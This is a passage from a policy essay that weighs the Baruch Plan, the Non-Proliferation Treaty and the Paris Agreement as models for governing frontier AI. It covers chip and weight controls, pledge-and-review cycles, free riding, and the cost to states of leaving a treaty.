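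The financier Bernard Baruch made the plan stricter before presenting it to the United Nations in June. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything. A few days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Under his proposal, the veto would stay and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

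Each country's plan required the other to go first. Baruch's would have allowed the United States to obtain the survey, then abandon the plan and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. The Soviet Union was secretly building bombs of its own, and Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with little assurance that this wasn't happening.

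The veto hardly mattered, although much of the argument was about it. The only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would have been war, which the other states could have fought without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

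### What AI researchers take from it

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had too many problems for better diplomacy to save it. An inspection system thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

American officials also thought they could risk failure. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car, and many officials expected the monopoly to last for years. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A government deciding whether to bargain away a lead in AI could easily overestimate that lead, as Groves did,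 especially because its own officials and companies would be estimating it.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, headed by Rufo Guerreschi, wants to try again. It blames the 1946 plan's failure on the way the treaty was negotiated and hopes to succeed with a better process. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, so a treaty should make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

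The historical record supports that last conclusion, though partial enforcement came late. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the NPT took effect in 1970. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* also starts from non-proliferation as a possible foundation for governing AI, because it finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. But it doubts that non-proliferation would work as well for AI as it did for nuclear weapons, and it considers an international monopoly as a final alternative. If it is right about both the historical record and the limits of non-proliferation, then non-proliferation, the feasible option, may be too weak, and an international monopoly may fail as it did in 1946.

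### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament and not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise never to acquire one, and open their nuclear material to IAEA inspectors. In return, every member may use civilian nuclear technology, and those that have it are supposed to help the rest.

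Members without the bomb also benefit from each other's restraint. Argentina has less reason to want a bomb if Brazil has none and inspectors can confirm it. For many governments, this assurance probably mattered more than help with a reactor.

Like auditors, the IAEA's inspectors take the amount of nuclear material at a plant at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the amount there at the end. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb, and it tries to detect if that much goes missing.

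Accounting for nuclear material is easiest at ordinary power stations, where the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on monitoring the process.

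Accounting also misses anything a state never declared. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the declared material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and found it in order while Iraq was secretly working on enrichment, partly at the same site. The secret programme came to light after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them look for traces of undeclared work, but states can choose whether to accept it. Inspectors can also do little about a state that leaves the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003.

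### The treaty's record, and the 2026 conference

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation but finds its record on disarmament much weaker. The United States also helped prevent proliferation by protecting countries such as Japan and West Germany and by pressing South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes.

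Members review the treaty every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts. The last one left out earlier criticism of states for modernising their arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. It also dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension, agreed in 1995, does not entitle the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely.

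Even the weaker text failed, which Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes mainly to a paragraph about Iran's breaches of its obligations that also stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran's delegate complained that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked Iran. Russia, China and Iran then blocked an attempt to adopt only the part about improving future reviews. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

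The treaty remains in force, and its members can fail to agree on a document without abandoning their obligations. But they have argued over disarmament for decades, and the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) criticises the five nuclear-armed states for refusing to compromise. Negotiators of an AI treaty with the same structure should expect the same complaint.

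### Uranium, chips and weights

An AI version of the NPT needs something to account for. Chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways, but weights hardly resemble it at all:

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few countries can enrich it | Few companies make the best ones | Ends once a copy is public |
| Traceability | Inspectors can weigh, sample and seal it | Owners can resell them or rent them out | Nearly impossible |
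| Civilian use | Mainly power stations | Most industries | Most industries |
| Copying | Impossible | Each one needs a factory | Costs almost nothing |

AI Frontiers acknowledges how concentrated the chip industry is. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Enrichment technology is less concentrated. Chips are also bulky in the quantities needed for large training runs. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10²⁶-operation training run would fill about 3,600 servers weighing some 470 tonnes, whereas enough uranium for a bomb takes up less than two litres.

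But companies sell so many chips that a large number can disappear without leaving an obvious gap. If manufacturers sold three million in a year and lost track of 1%, the missing 30,000 would be enough for that training run. The reprocessing plant has the same problem, but it also has cameras, which chip sales lack. Leaks of chips are less serious than leaks of plutonium in one respect. Chips become outdated in a few years, while plutonium stays usable for decades, so a country that smuggled chips once would have to keep doing it.

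The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows how hard it can be to trace chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that American officials began investigating the company in 2024. In November 2026 Singapore confirmed that it had looked into servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on to another country. Malaysia was investigating too. US senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export, which would make controls on chips more like those on uranium.

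#### Using chips from another country

People can also use chips remotely, which they cannot do with uranium. Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centres in South-East Asia. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that this was legal because the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

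On 19 November 2026 the bureau narrowed that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Sites that share their work over a network count as one.

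At present, 760 such chips are too few for the training run in the example, which needs 38 times as many. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, 760 chips will be enough in about 19 months. If efficiency only triples each year, it will take a little over three years. So unless the bureau keeps lowering the number, the rule will become less effective over time, much as a limit on the size of training runs would.

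The Bureau of Industry and Security has also tried to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. Its summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is, but to apply this exemption a data centre would have to know what its customer was computing.

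American chip policy has been too inconsistent to resemble that of a settled cartel. In January 2026 the same bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. In November Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Tang. Nuclear suppliers make political exceptions too. In 2008 they allowed trade with India, which had tested weapons and never joined the NPT. But the exception for India did less damage to the nuclear regime than a similar one for China would do to chip controls, because China is the main country those controls are meant to restrain.

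#### Weights cannot be safeguarded in the same way

The United States briefly planned to control model weights as well. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the export category for weights.

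Material accounting can't work for model weights. If someone steals 25 kilograms of uranium, the plant holds less than its records show, but a laboratory whose weights have been stolen still has all of them. The thief could send a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly online within about a week.

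Other companies publish their weights deliberately, and the best open-weight models come from China. An American ban on publication would not affect those models, so any control on weights would need China's agreement. Even then, no one could recall the models already in circulation.

Publishing a safe version of a model doesn't help much either. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report held that the Authority could supply states with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, but this proved technically impossible. Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals through further training. Inspectors could act reliably only before the weights exist, while a company is still using thousands of chips to produce them.

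### Is non-proliferation the wrong framework?

AI Frontiers objects that a non-proliferation regime would restrict the wrong things. If open-weight models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, a state has little need to stockpile restricted chips, and controlling frontier models won't control the uses that matter. Restrictions also encourage other countries to develop substitutes. On this view, export controls delay the spread of a general-purpose technology but cannot prevent it.

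The usual reply is that only frontier training needs control. OpenAI's 2023 proposal took this approach by exempting projects below a threshold. The nuclear regime is also selective. It doesn't restrict all physics research or stop hospitals from using radioactive material, and it controls uranium enriched to 90% far more strictly than uranium enriched to 5%. A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would not restrict most companies that use AI.

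Whether this reply works depends on the danger. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and an open-weight model can do the same eight months later. Controlling the frontier then provides at most eight months to prepare vaccines and screen DNA orders. A rival's decisive lead, or a loss of control during an intelligence recursion, would probably begin at the frontier, so restricting the frontier could prevent either one as long as the threshold kept up with better training methods. AI Frontiers' objection is therefore strong against a treaty on misuse but much weaker against one on superintelligence, an idea the commentary calls ambiguous and unproven.

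McNamara also argues that the NPT helped attach a stigma to nuclear weapons, and he hopes a global framework could do the same for dangerous AI practices. This seems more plausible for a specific practice, such as handing AI research over to unsupervised systems, than for frontier AI as a whole. Governments that would be embarrassed to be caught building a nuclear weapon publicly promote their AI investments.

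### What would the other states get?

Under an AI version of the NPT, states without frontier AI would promise not to develop it. In return, frontier states could offer access to their best models at a guaranteed price, a share of computing power, or help in applying AI to medicine and public services. A hosted model is safer to share than a reactor because the host can monitor its use and cut off a customer. Canada supplied India with a reactor for peaceful purposes, but India used plutonium from it in the nuclear device it tested in 1974.

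That control makes the offer less attractive, since a government would hesitate to run its hospitals or tax office on a service that a foreign company could switch off. The IAEA has addressed a similar fear with a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which can supply a member whose normal supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An AI treaty could create an internationally run data centre on the same principle. The data centre would have to compete with open-weight models, which are somewhat less capable but which nobody can switch off.

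The larger difficulty is that states that agreed not to develop frontier AI would give up more each year. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state has a secure second strike, and that AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops mattering. A country that gave up the bomb in 1970 had not given up much more by 2026. If frontier AI added 3% a year to the economies of the states that had it, and shared access added 2% a year to the others, the frontier economies would gain about 22% relative to the others over 20 years, even with such generous sharing. The other states might also doubt that the frontier states would ever limit themselves, given how the five nuclear powers have treated their promise to disarm.

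There is already some evidence of how states react to unequal rules on AI. The Biden administration's 2025 rule would have sorted all countries into tiers for buying advanced chips, but the Trump administration dropped it amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The November 2026 rule is also unequal. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for American-owned companies there if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade ministry had declared that it would not let others use the country to get around export controls. States may accept such rules from a supplier they depend on, but under the NPT non-nuclear states had to give up the option of building nuclear weapons permanently, and they demanded something in return.

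## The Paris Agreement's system of national pledges and reviews

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to the rest. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own pledge, and nearly every country has joined. People who want an AI treaty with membership that wide therefore often use the Paris Agreement as their starting point.

### Why countries free ride

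Smaller numbers make the earlier example of ten equal countries easier to extend. Suppose each cut costs the country making it 4 and gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 1. A country then loses 3 if it alone makes a cut, gains 6 if all ten do, and gains 9 if only the other nine do. Whatever the others do, it is better off by 3 if it makes no cut.

A smaller group can still do some good. If five countries cut emissions, each of them gains 1, while the five that do nothing gain 5 each. But any member could raise its gain from 1 to 4 by dropping out, and the remaining four would then gain nothing.

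A treaty can change this calculation by making a country lose more than 3 if it does nothing. Paris relies mainly on reputation for this, which works only if other governments notice a weak effort and are willing to criticise it. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that states may prefer to keep quiet, because criticising another's record draws attention to their own.

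### From negotiated targets to national pledges

The Kyoto Protocol set a binding emissions target for each industrialised country. Governments negotiated the targets in 1997 and settled on cuts from 1990 levels of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan. Harvard International Review suggests that these strict, negotiated targets probably discouraged some countries from taking part, including the United States. The few dozen countries that did take part paid for a benefit that everyone shared.

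Paris starts from national decisions instead, in a cycle with four steps:

1. **Pledge.** Each party submits a "nationally determined contribution," usually a cut in emissions by a certain year.
2. **Report.** Every two years it reports its emissions and its progress, using common methods, and outside experts review the report.
3. **Stocktake.** Every five years the parties assess how far they have come together towards the treaty's goals.
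4. **Stronger pledge.** Each party takes the stocktake into account in its next pledge, which should go further than the last one.

The first stocktake ended in December 2023, and the next pledges, with targets for 2035, were due in early 2025. A stocktake assesses the world's combined effort, not individual countries, so a government with a weak pledge can still agree that the world must do more.

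### Which duties are binding

The Paris Agreement is a treaty under international law, but it contains few precise, enforceable duties, as *The Paris Agreement A New Beginning* (2022) notes. Each party must submit a pledge every five years, report on its progress and take part in the reviews. According to a United Nations legal note, a party doesn't have to achieve its pledge, so in that respect the pledges are not legally binding.

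The treaty also requires parties to pursue measures at home "with the aim of achieving" their pledges, and lawyers disagree about how much this demands. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* contrasts Daniel Bodansky's suggestion that the sentence expresses an aim with Lavanya Rajamani's view that it creates a binding duty of conduct, meaning a duty to make a real effort whatever the result. Under such a duty, a government that promised a 40% cut, tried seriously and managed 30% has not broken the treaty, but one that promised 40% and adopted no measures has. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice took a position close to Rajamani's. It advised, in a non-binding opinion, that states must act with due diligence and have only limited freedom over what they pledge.

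On the last day of the Paris conference, the American delegation noticed that the final text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, where it had expected "should." "Shall" would have made the targets binding, and binding targets might have needed approval from the US Senate, which President Barack Obama was unlikely to get. The conference's secretariat changed the word as a technical correction, and the parties adopted the treaty that evening.

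*Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* describes the non-binding pledges as a serious weakness, though it acknowledges that studies comparing binding and non-binding commitments have mostly been inconclusive. In *Does the legally binding character of the Paris climate change agreement matter*, Bodansky calls binding commitments a "double-edged sword," because they may lead states to stay out or to promise less. A government that expects to cut emissions by 30% may pledge only 20% if it fears punishment for falling short.

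Even the binding duties are weak in practice. By the end of September 2025, more than seven months after the deadline, only 60 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Those parties produced 63% of the world's emissions. A year later, about a third of countries still had not submitted a 2035 target.

### What the pledges have achieved

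Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the distance between the pledges and the treaty's goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. It published the newest Emissions Gap Report in October 2026. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) gives the two main projections for 2100: 2.6°C of warming if countries do everything they have pledged, and 2.8°C if they only continue their current policies. The figures have moved around in recent years:

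| Year of report | If countries keep their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The ranges exist because some poorer countries made part of their pledges conditional on foreign help. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Nations must close huge emissions gap in new climate pledges* (2024) gives warming of 2.6°C with the conditional parts and 2.8°C without them.

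The new pledges barely contributed to the improvement in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). New methods accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and the coming American withdrawal from Paris would cancel another 0.1°C. In 2026 UNEP attributed the worse projection to that withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group, reached similar results in November. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and finds that progress has stalled for five years in a row.

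The Paris Agreement is failing to meet its own goal. UNEP calls a larger breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable" in a summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Fully implementing the new pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Even staying below 2°C would take a cut of 24%, and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century would take 45%.

The projections also suggest that weak pledges are a bigger problem than broken ones. Getting from 2.8°C to 2°C means avoiding 0.8°C of warming, but perfect compliance with every pledge would avoid only 0.2°C. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, observes that the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway.

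He also warns that a smaller gap between the pledges and the best remaining route to 1.5°C can be mistaken for success. The gap for 2035 is now 16 billion tonnes, but it would be 25 billion if measured against the previous year's route. It is smaller because years of delay put the easier routes out of reach, so UNEP had to adopt a worse one as its benchmark.

The Paris system looks more successful when the present is compared with 2015. According to UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025), pledges at that time pointed to 3–3.5°C of warming, and the commitments that Paris inspired have lowered the projection by about one degree. The 2026 projection of 2.6°C puts the improvement at 0.4–0.9°C. Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

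It is hard to say how much of this Paris caused, because nobody can observe the same decade without it. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments might have adopted some of those policies anyway. Solar and wind power also spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts. In the ten-country example, if the cost of a cut fell from 4 to 0.8, each country would gain by cutting emissions on its own, and free riding would disappear. Cheap solar power has had some of this effect, and the subsidies that made it cheap began well before 2015. Temperatures would keep rising even under a successful treaty until the world's net emissions were close to zero. Their continued rise, which Harvard International Review counts against the agreement, is therefore a poor test of it.

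The Paris Agreement has probably helped, though nobody can measure well by how much. Even a modest contribution is valuable for the climate, since each tenth of a degree of warming avoided reduces the damage.

### Proposals for an AI version

In Pearls and Irritations, Ana Palacio argues for adding nuclear-style verification to Paris's flexible commitments because testing and limits have to make up for missing trust. Her "AI Paris Agreement" would have common definitions of frontier models and thresholds above which those models get closer scrutiny. States would have to report incidents, protect model weights and accept independent testing of systems that could threaten, for example, biological safety or critical infrastructure. Technical bodies would keep revising the rules, and political bodies could impose consequences on states that ignored their commitments. Narrow, low-risk uses of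 AI would get little oversight.

The two halves of Palacio's proposal conflict. Mandatory reports, outside testing and consequences would make the pledges more credible, but Paris attracted nearly every country partly because it had so little of this. States allowed to choose their tests would probably choose ones they expected to pass, but if the tests were compulsory, the agreement would face Kyoto's problem of important countries staying out. Palacio acknowledges that the United States and China each fear falling behind and that the output of AI is hard to verify, but she doesn't explain why they would accept nuclear-style tests within a flexible agreement when they have not accepted them anywhere else.

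*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a paper abstract from the National University of Singapore, concludes from earlier literature that imposing goals on states does not increase participation and that leaving them complete freedom does not produce results. It proposes combining national commitments, shared goals and peer accountability. States would introduce this system in phases, with allowances and technical help for developing countries. The rules would be divided into layers and by domain.

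Dividing by domain is the more useful idea. States could set their own goals for AI in hiring, for example, and still agree on a common rule about biological weapons. Someone would have to decide which domains were too dangerous for self-chosen goals, and a government with a strong AI industry would have reasons to keep that list short.

Harvard International Review is more cautious about treaties. It finds that most experts who compare AI with climate change recommend a body like the IPCC, a role that a new UN scientific panel on AI now partly fills. It says a broad agreement would still have some value as a sign that rivals can cooperate.

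### One pledge cycle, step by step

A hypothetical country with three frontier AI companies joins an AI version of the Paris Agreement in January 2027. In its first pledge, it promises that its companies will test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations for the ability to help build biological weapons, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect their model weights from criminal gangs, and spend a tenth of their computing power on safety research.

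A year later the country reports that its companies tested 14 models and retrained two that did badly. It lists nine incidents and no known thefts, and says that safety research took 8% of computing power. So far the process works much as it does under the Paris Agreement. Outside experts can ask how the companies ran the tests and why they missed the target for safety research.

A stocktake like the Paris Agreement's would not work for AI because AI pledges have no common unit. When one country cuts 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and another cuts 100 million, the total is 300 million tonnes, and scientists can estimate how much warming that prevents. Suppose instead that one country reports 14 AI tests, a second promises to license AI developers and reports 40 incidents, and a third promises to release no open weights above a certain level of ability. The second country's incident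 count is hard to interpret, because its AI may be more dangerous or its companies may be more honest. Nobody can add a count of tests to a licensing law and work out how much safer the world has become.

The last step needs a common unit too, because each pledge should be stronger than the one before. If the first country lowered its threshold to 10²⁴ operations but dropped its promise on safety research, reviewers would have no agreed way to decide whether its new pledge was stronger or weaker.

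Climate negotiators also had to construct their unit. A tonne of methane causes as much warming as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, or about 80 over 20 years, and the parties chose to use a century. Even with an agreed unit, the totals can differ. UNEP estimates that the new pledges will cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035, while another UN report published six days later put the cut at 6%, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). So a unit for AI wouldn't have to be perfect. But methane and carbon dioxide both trap heat, which physicists can measure, whereas an AI-assisted fraud and an AI system that escapes its operators have no common physical effect.

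Compute is the most obvious unit for AI pledges, but a pledge based on it would go out of date quickly. Suppose a country promises that its companies will no more than double the size of their largest training run each year. If training efficiency triples every year, the largest run can become six times as effective each year, and nearly 8,000 times as effective over a five-year cycle, without breaking the promise. A pledge based on test scores would stay useful for longer, but companies can train their models to do well on known tests. The probability of catastrophe would be the ideal unit, since it is what people most want to reduce, but experts' estimates of it differ too widely for anyone to hold a government to one.

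Emissions are also easier to monitor from outside than AI would be. UNEP can estimate a country's emissions without its cooperation, because outsiders can work out much of the total from the coal, oil and gas it burns. In 2025 the US government asked UNEP to remove American data from its report, and UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, refused, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. If a country left an AI agreement, satellites would still show its data centres, but other governments would no longer be able to monitor its tests, its incidents or the security of its model weights.

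### Where the climate comparison breaks down

#### Decades against months

UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. A weak round of pledges therefore does harm, but a later round can make up for some of it. By contrast, an AI pledge written five years before December 2026 would have predated ChatGPT and covered none of the systems that now worry governments.

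International reviews are slow, which limits the natural fix of shortening the cycle. The first climate stocktake took about two years, and the next pledges were due more than a year after it ended. An AI agreement could instead require a review whenever a model passed a certain test. This would help if the tests were good and companies reported the results promptly, though not much if AI began to improve itself within weeks.

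#### Adding up against one actor crossing a line

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global goods by how countries' efforts combine. A stable climate depends on everyone's total effort. If nine of the ten countries in the earlier example cut their emissions, the world gets 90% of the benefit. Eradicating a disease is instead a "weakest link" good, which depends on the country that does least. Every other country had to keep up its defences against smallpox until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977.

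The incentives change too. Suppose that each of the ten countries still pays 4 to act and receives 10 if all of them act, but that nobody receives anything if even one fails. A country no longer benefits from free riding, because holding back when the rest are acting would lose it its own net gain of 6. But each country has to rely on all of the others. If each of the other nine is 95% likely to do its part, the chance that all nine will is 63%, and acting is worth 2.3 on average. If each is 90% likely, the chance falls to 39% and acting brings a small expected loss, even though that level of participation would be excellent for the climate.

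Some dangers from AI look like weakest-link problems. However careful everyone else had been, a single company could release model weights that help terrorists make a pathogen, or lose control of a system that then copies itself abroad. Pledge and review is poorly suited to such dangers because it lets the most reckless participant set its own standard.

A reasonable objection is that the risk of a sudden harm can still add up across developers. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk is 9.6%, and it falls by about half a percentage point for each developer that halves its own risk. Partial participation would then still reduce the risk, much as it reduces emissions.

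This works when developers are about equally careful. Suppose instead that one of the ten has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the other nine have 1% each, for a total of 27%. If the nine careful developers all halve their risks, the total falls only to 23.5%. If the reckless one becomes as careful as the rest, it falls to 9.6%. When each developer or government sets its own commitments under an agreement, most of the effort will probably come from the nine careful developers.

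#### Many emitters against few developers

More than 190 parties have joined the Paris Agreement, while only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, so AI looks easier to govern in this respect. If the ten countries in the example merged into two of equal size, a cut that cost 4 would bring 5 to the country making it, and both countries would cut without a treaty. Having fewer parties also makes it easier to spot cheating and to bargain directly.

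But this weakens the case for copying Paris in particular. Governments accepted self-chosen pledges largely because so many countries could not agree on binding targets. Two governments that wanted limits on frontier AI could negotiate the same rule for both, as the superpowers did with missiles. The number of actors may not stay small either, because once open-weight models catch up, thousands of users can pose a danger that at first came from a few developers.

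#### Shared costs against a rival's advantage

In the climate example, a country that breaks its promise saves 3, and each of the others loses 1. The loss is annoying but doesn't threaten their security, and most can carry on with their own plans. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, UNEP's warming projection rose by about 0.1°C. But if the United States or China broke a promise not to race towards superintelligence, the other would fear permanent domination and have little reason to keep its own promise.

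Harvard International Review doubts that the United States and China have as much political will to regulate themselves on AI as on climate, noting that many Americans expect more regulation to give Chinese companies a "leg up." Climate policy also involves rivalry, and governments have long worried that factories would move to countries with laxer rules. But cutting emissions can also help a country compete, as China has shown by dominating solar panel manufacturing. Safer AI might likewise sell better, but promising to delay a more capable model brings no such reward unless rivals delay too.

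Reporting also raises the fear of spying that troubles AI inspections, whereas no army learns anything useful from another country's methane figures.

### What pledges could still do

Supporters of the Paris model can reply that pledges are a way to start. The 1992 UN climate convention had governments report their emissions before any of them accepted binding cuts. When they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol five years later, they could measure the targets against national figures for 1990. AI has nothing comparable yet. If governments began by agreeing what counts as a serious AI incident and reporting such incidents in the same format, later negotiators would have a baseline, and officials in rival countries would get used to dealing with each other. Governments could do this without first agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence is.

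This is the best argument for an AI Paris Agreement, and it mostly concerns reporting. The pledges could do harm if governments used them to delay stricter rules. Countries have also had more than 30 years to develop the climate regime's practices, and their pledges still fall far short of the agreement's goals.

Pledges may suit widespread, lesser harms better than catastrophic ones. The damage from AI-generated fraud and disinformation, and from unfair decisions made with AI at banks or hospitals, adds up, so even partial progress helps. Governments also disagree about how to regulate these harms. Harvard International Review cites scholars who describe the American approach as market-driven, the European one as rights-driven and the Chinese one as state-driven. It would be hard to write a single rule for all three, but each could set its own goals and report on them.

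However, many of these harms fall mainly on the country that allows them. If a biased system denies loans to French customers, France has reason to fix it whether or not Brazil does the same, so there is little free riding. A treaty is more useful when the harm crosses borders, as when a gang in one country uses AI to defraud pensioners in another. Pledges to investigate such gangs and share evidence would help even if some countries stayed out, and police could count the cases and the money lost.

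For the few dangers that a single developer could cause, governments would need a common minimum standard that nobody could choose to lower. Rich countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poor ones because an outbreak anywhere threatened everyone. Money and technical help might likewise raise AI safety standards in countries that lack experts, but they would do little about a careless company in the United States or China that already has plenty of money and expertise.

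## Penalties and rewards that keep states in a treaty

A minimum standard binds only the states that stay in the treaty, and most treaties let members leave. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003.

### What leaving cost the United States

A party to the Paris Agreement can give notice of withdrawal after three years of membership, and its exit takes effect a year later. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but he could not give notice until November 2019 because the agreement had entered into force in November 2016. The United States left on 4 November 2020, according to a timeline from Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme. President Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the country was back in by 19 February 2021, three and a half months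 after leaving.

Washington's second exit from the Paris Agreement was faster because the three-year wait was already over. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025), records that Washington announced its withdrawal on 27 January 2025, to take effect a year later. Washington has also given notice that it is leaving the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 climate convention, and that exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second notice, *United States of America* (2026).

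The Paris Agreement has no penalty for leaving. In *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (UN Climate Change, 2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said the American retreat could only harm the country's economy, jobs and living standards as fires, floods and storms got worse. But the damage from those disasters depends on the whole world's emissions, so a country suffers it whether or not it is a member.

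There was one possible penalty for leaving the Paris Agreement. In February 2018 the European Commission said the European Union would not sign trade agreements with countries outside the Paris Agreement. In July 2025, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal for the second time, the EU agreed a trade deal with it anyway. The EU was facing American tariffs and had a lot to lose from a quarrel.

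### What leaving cost North Korea

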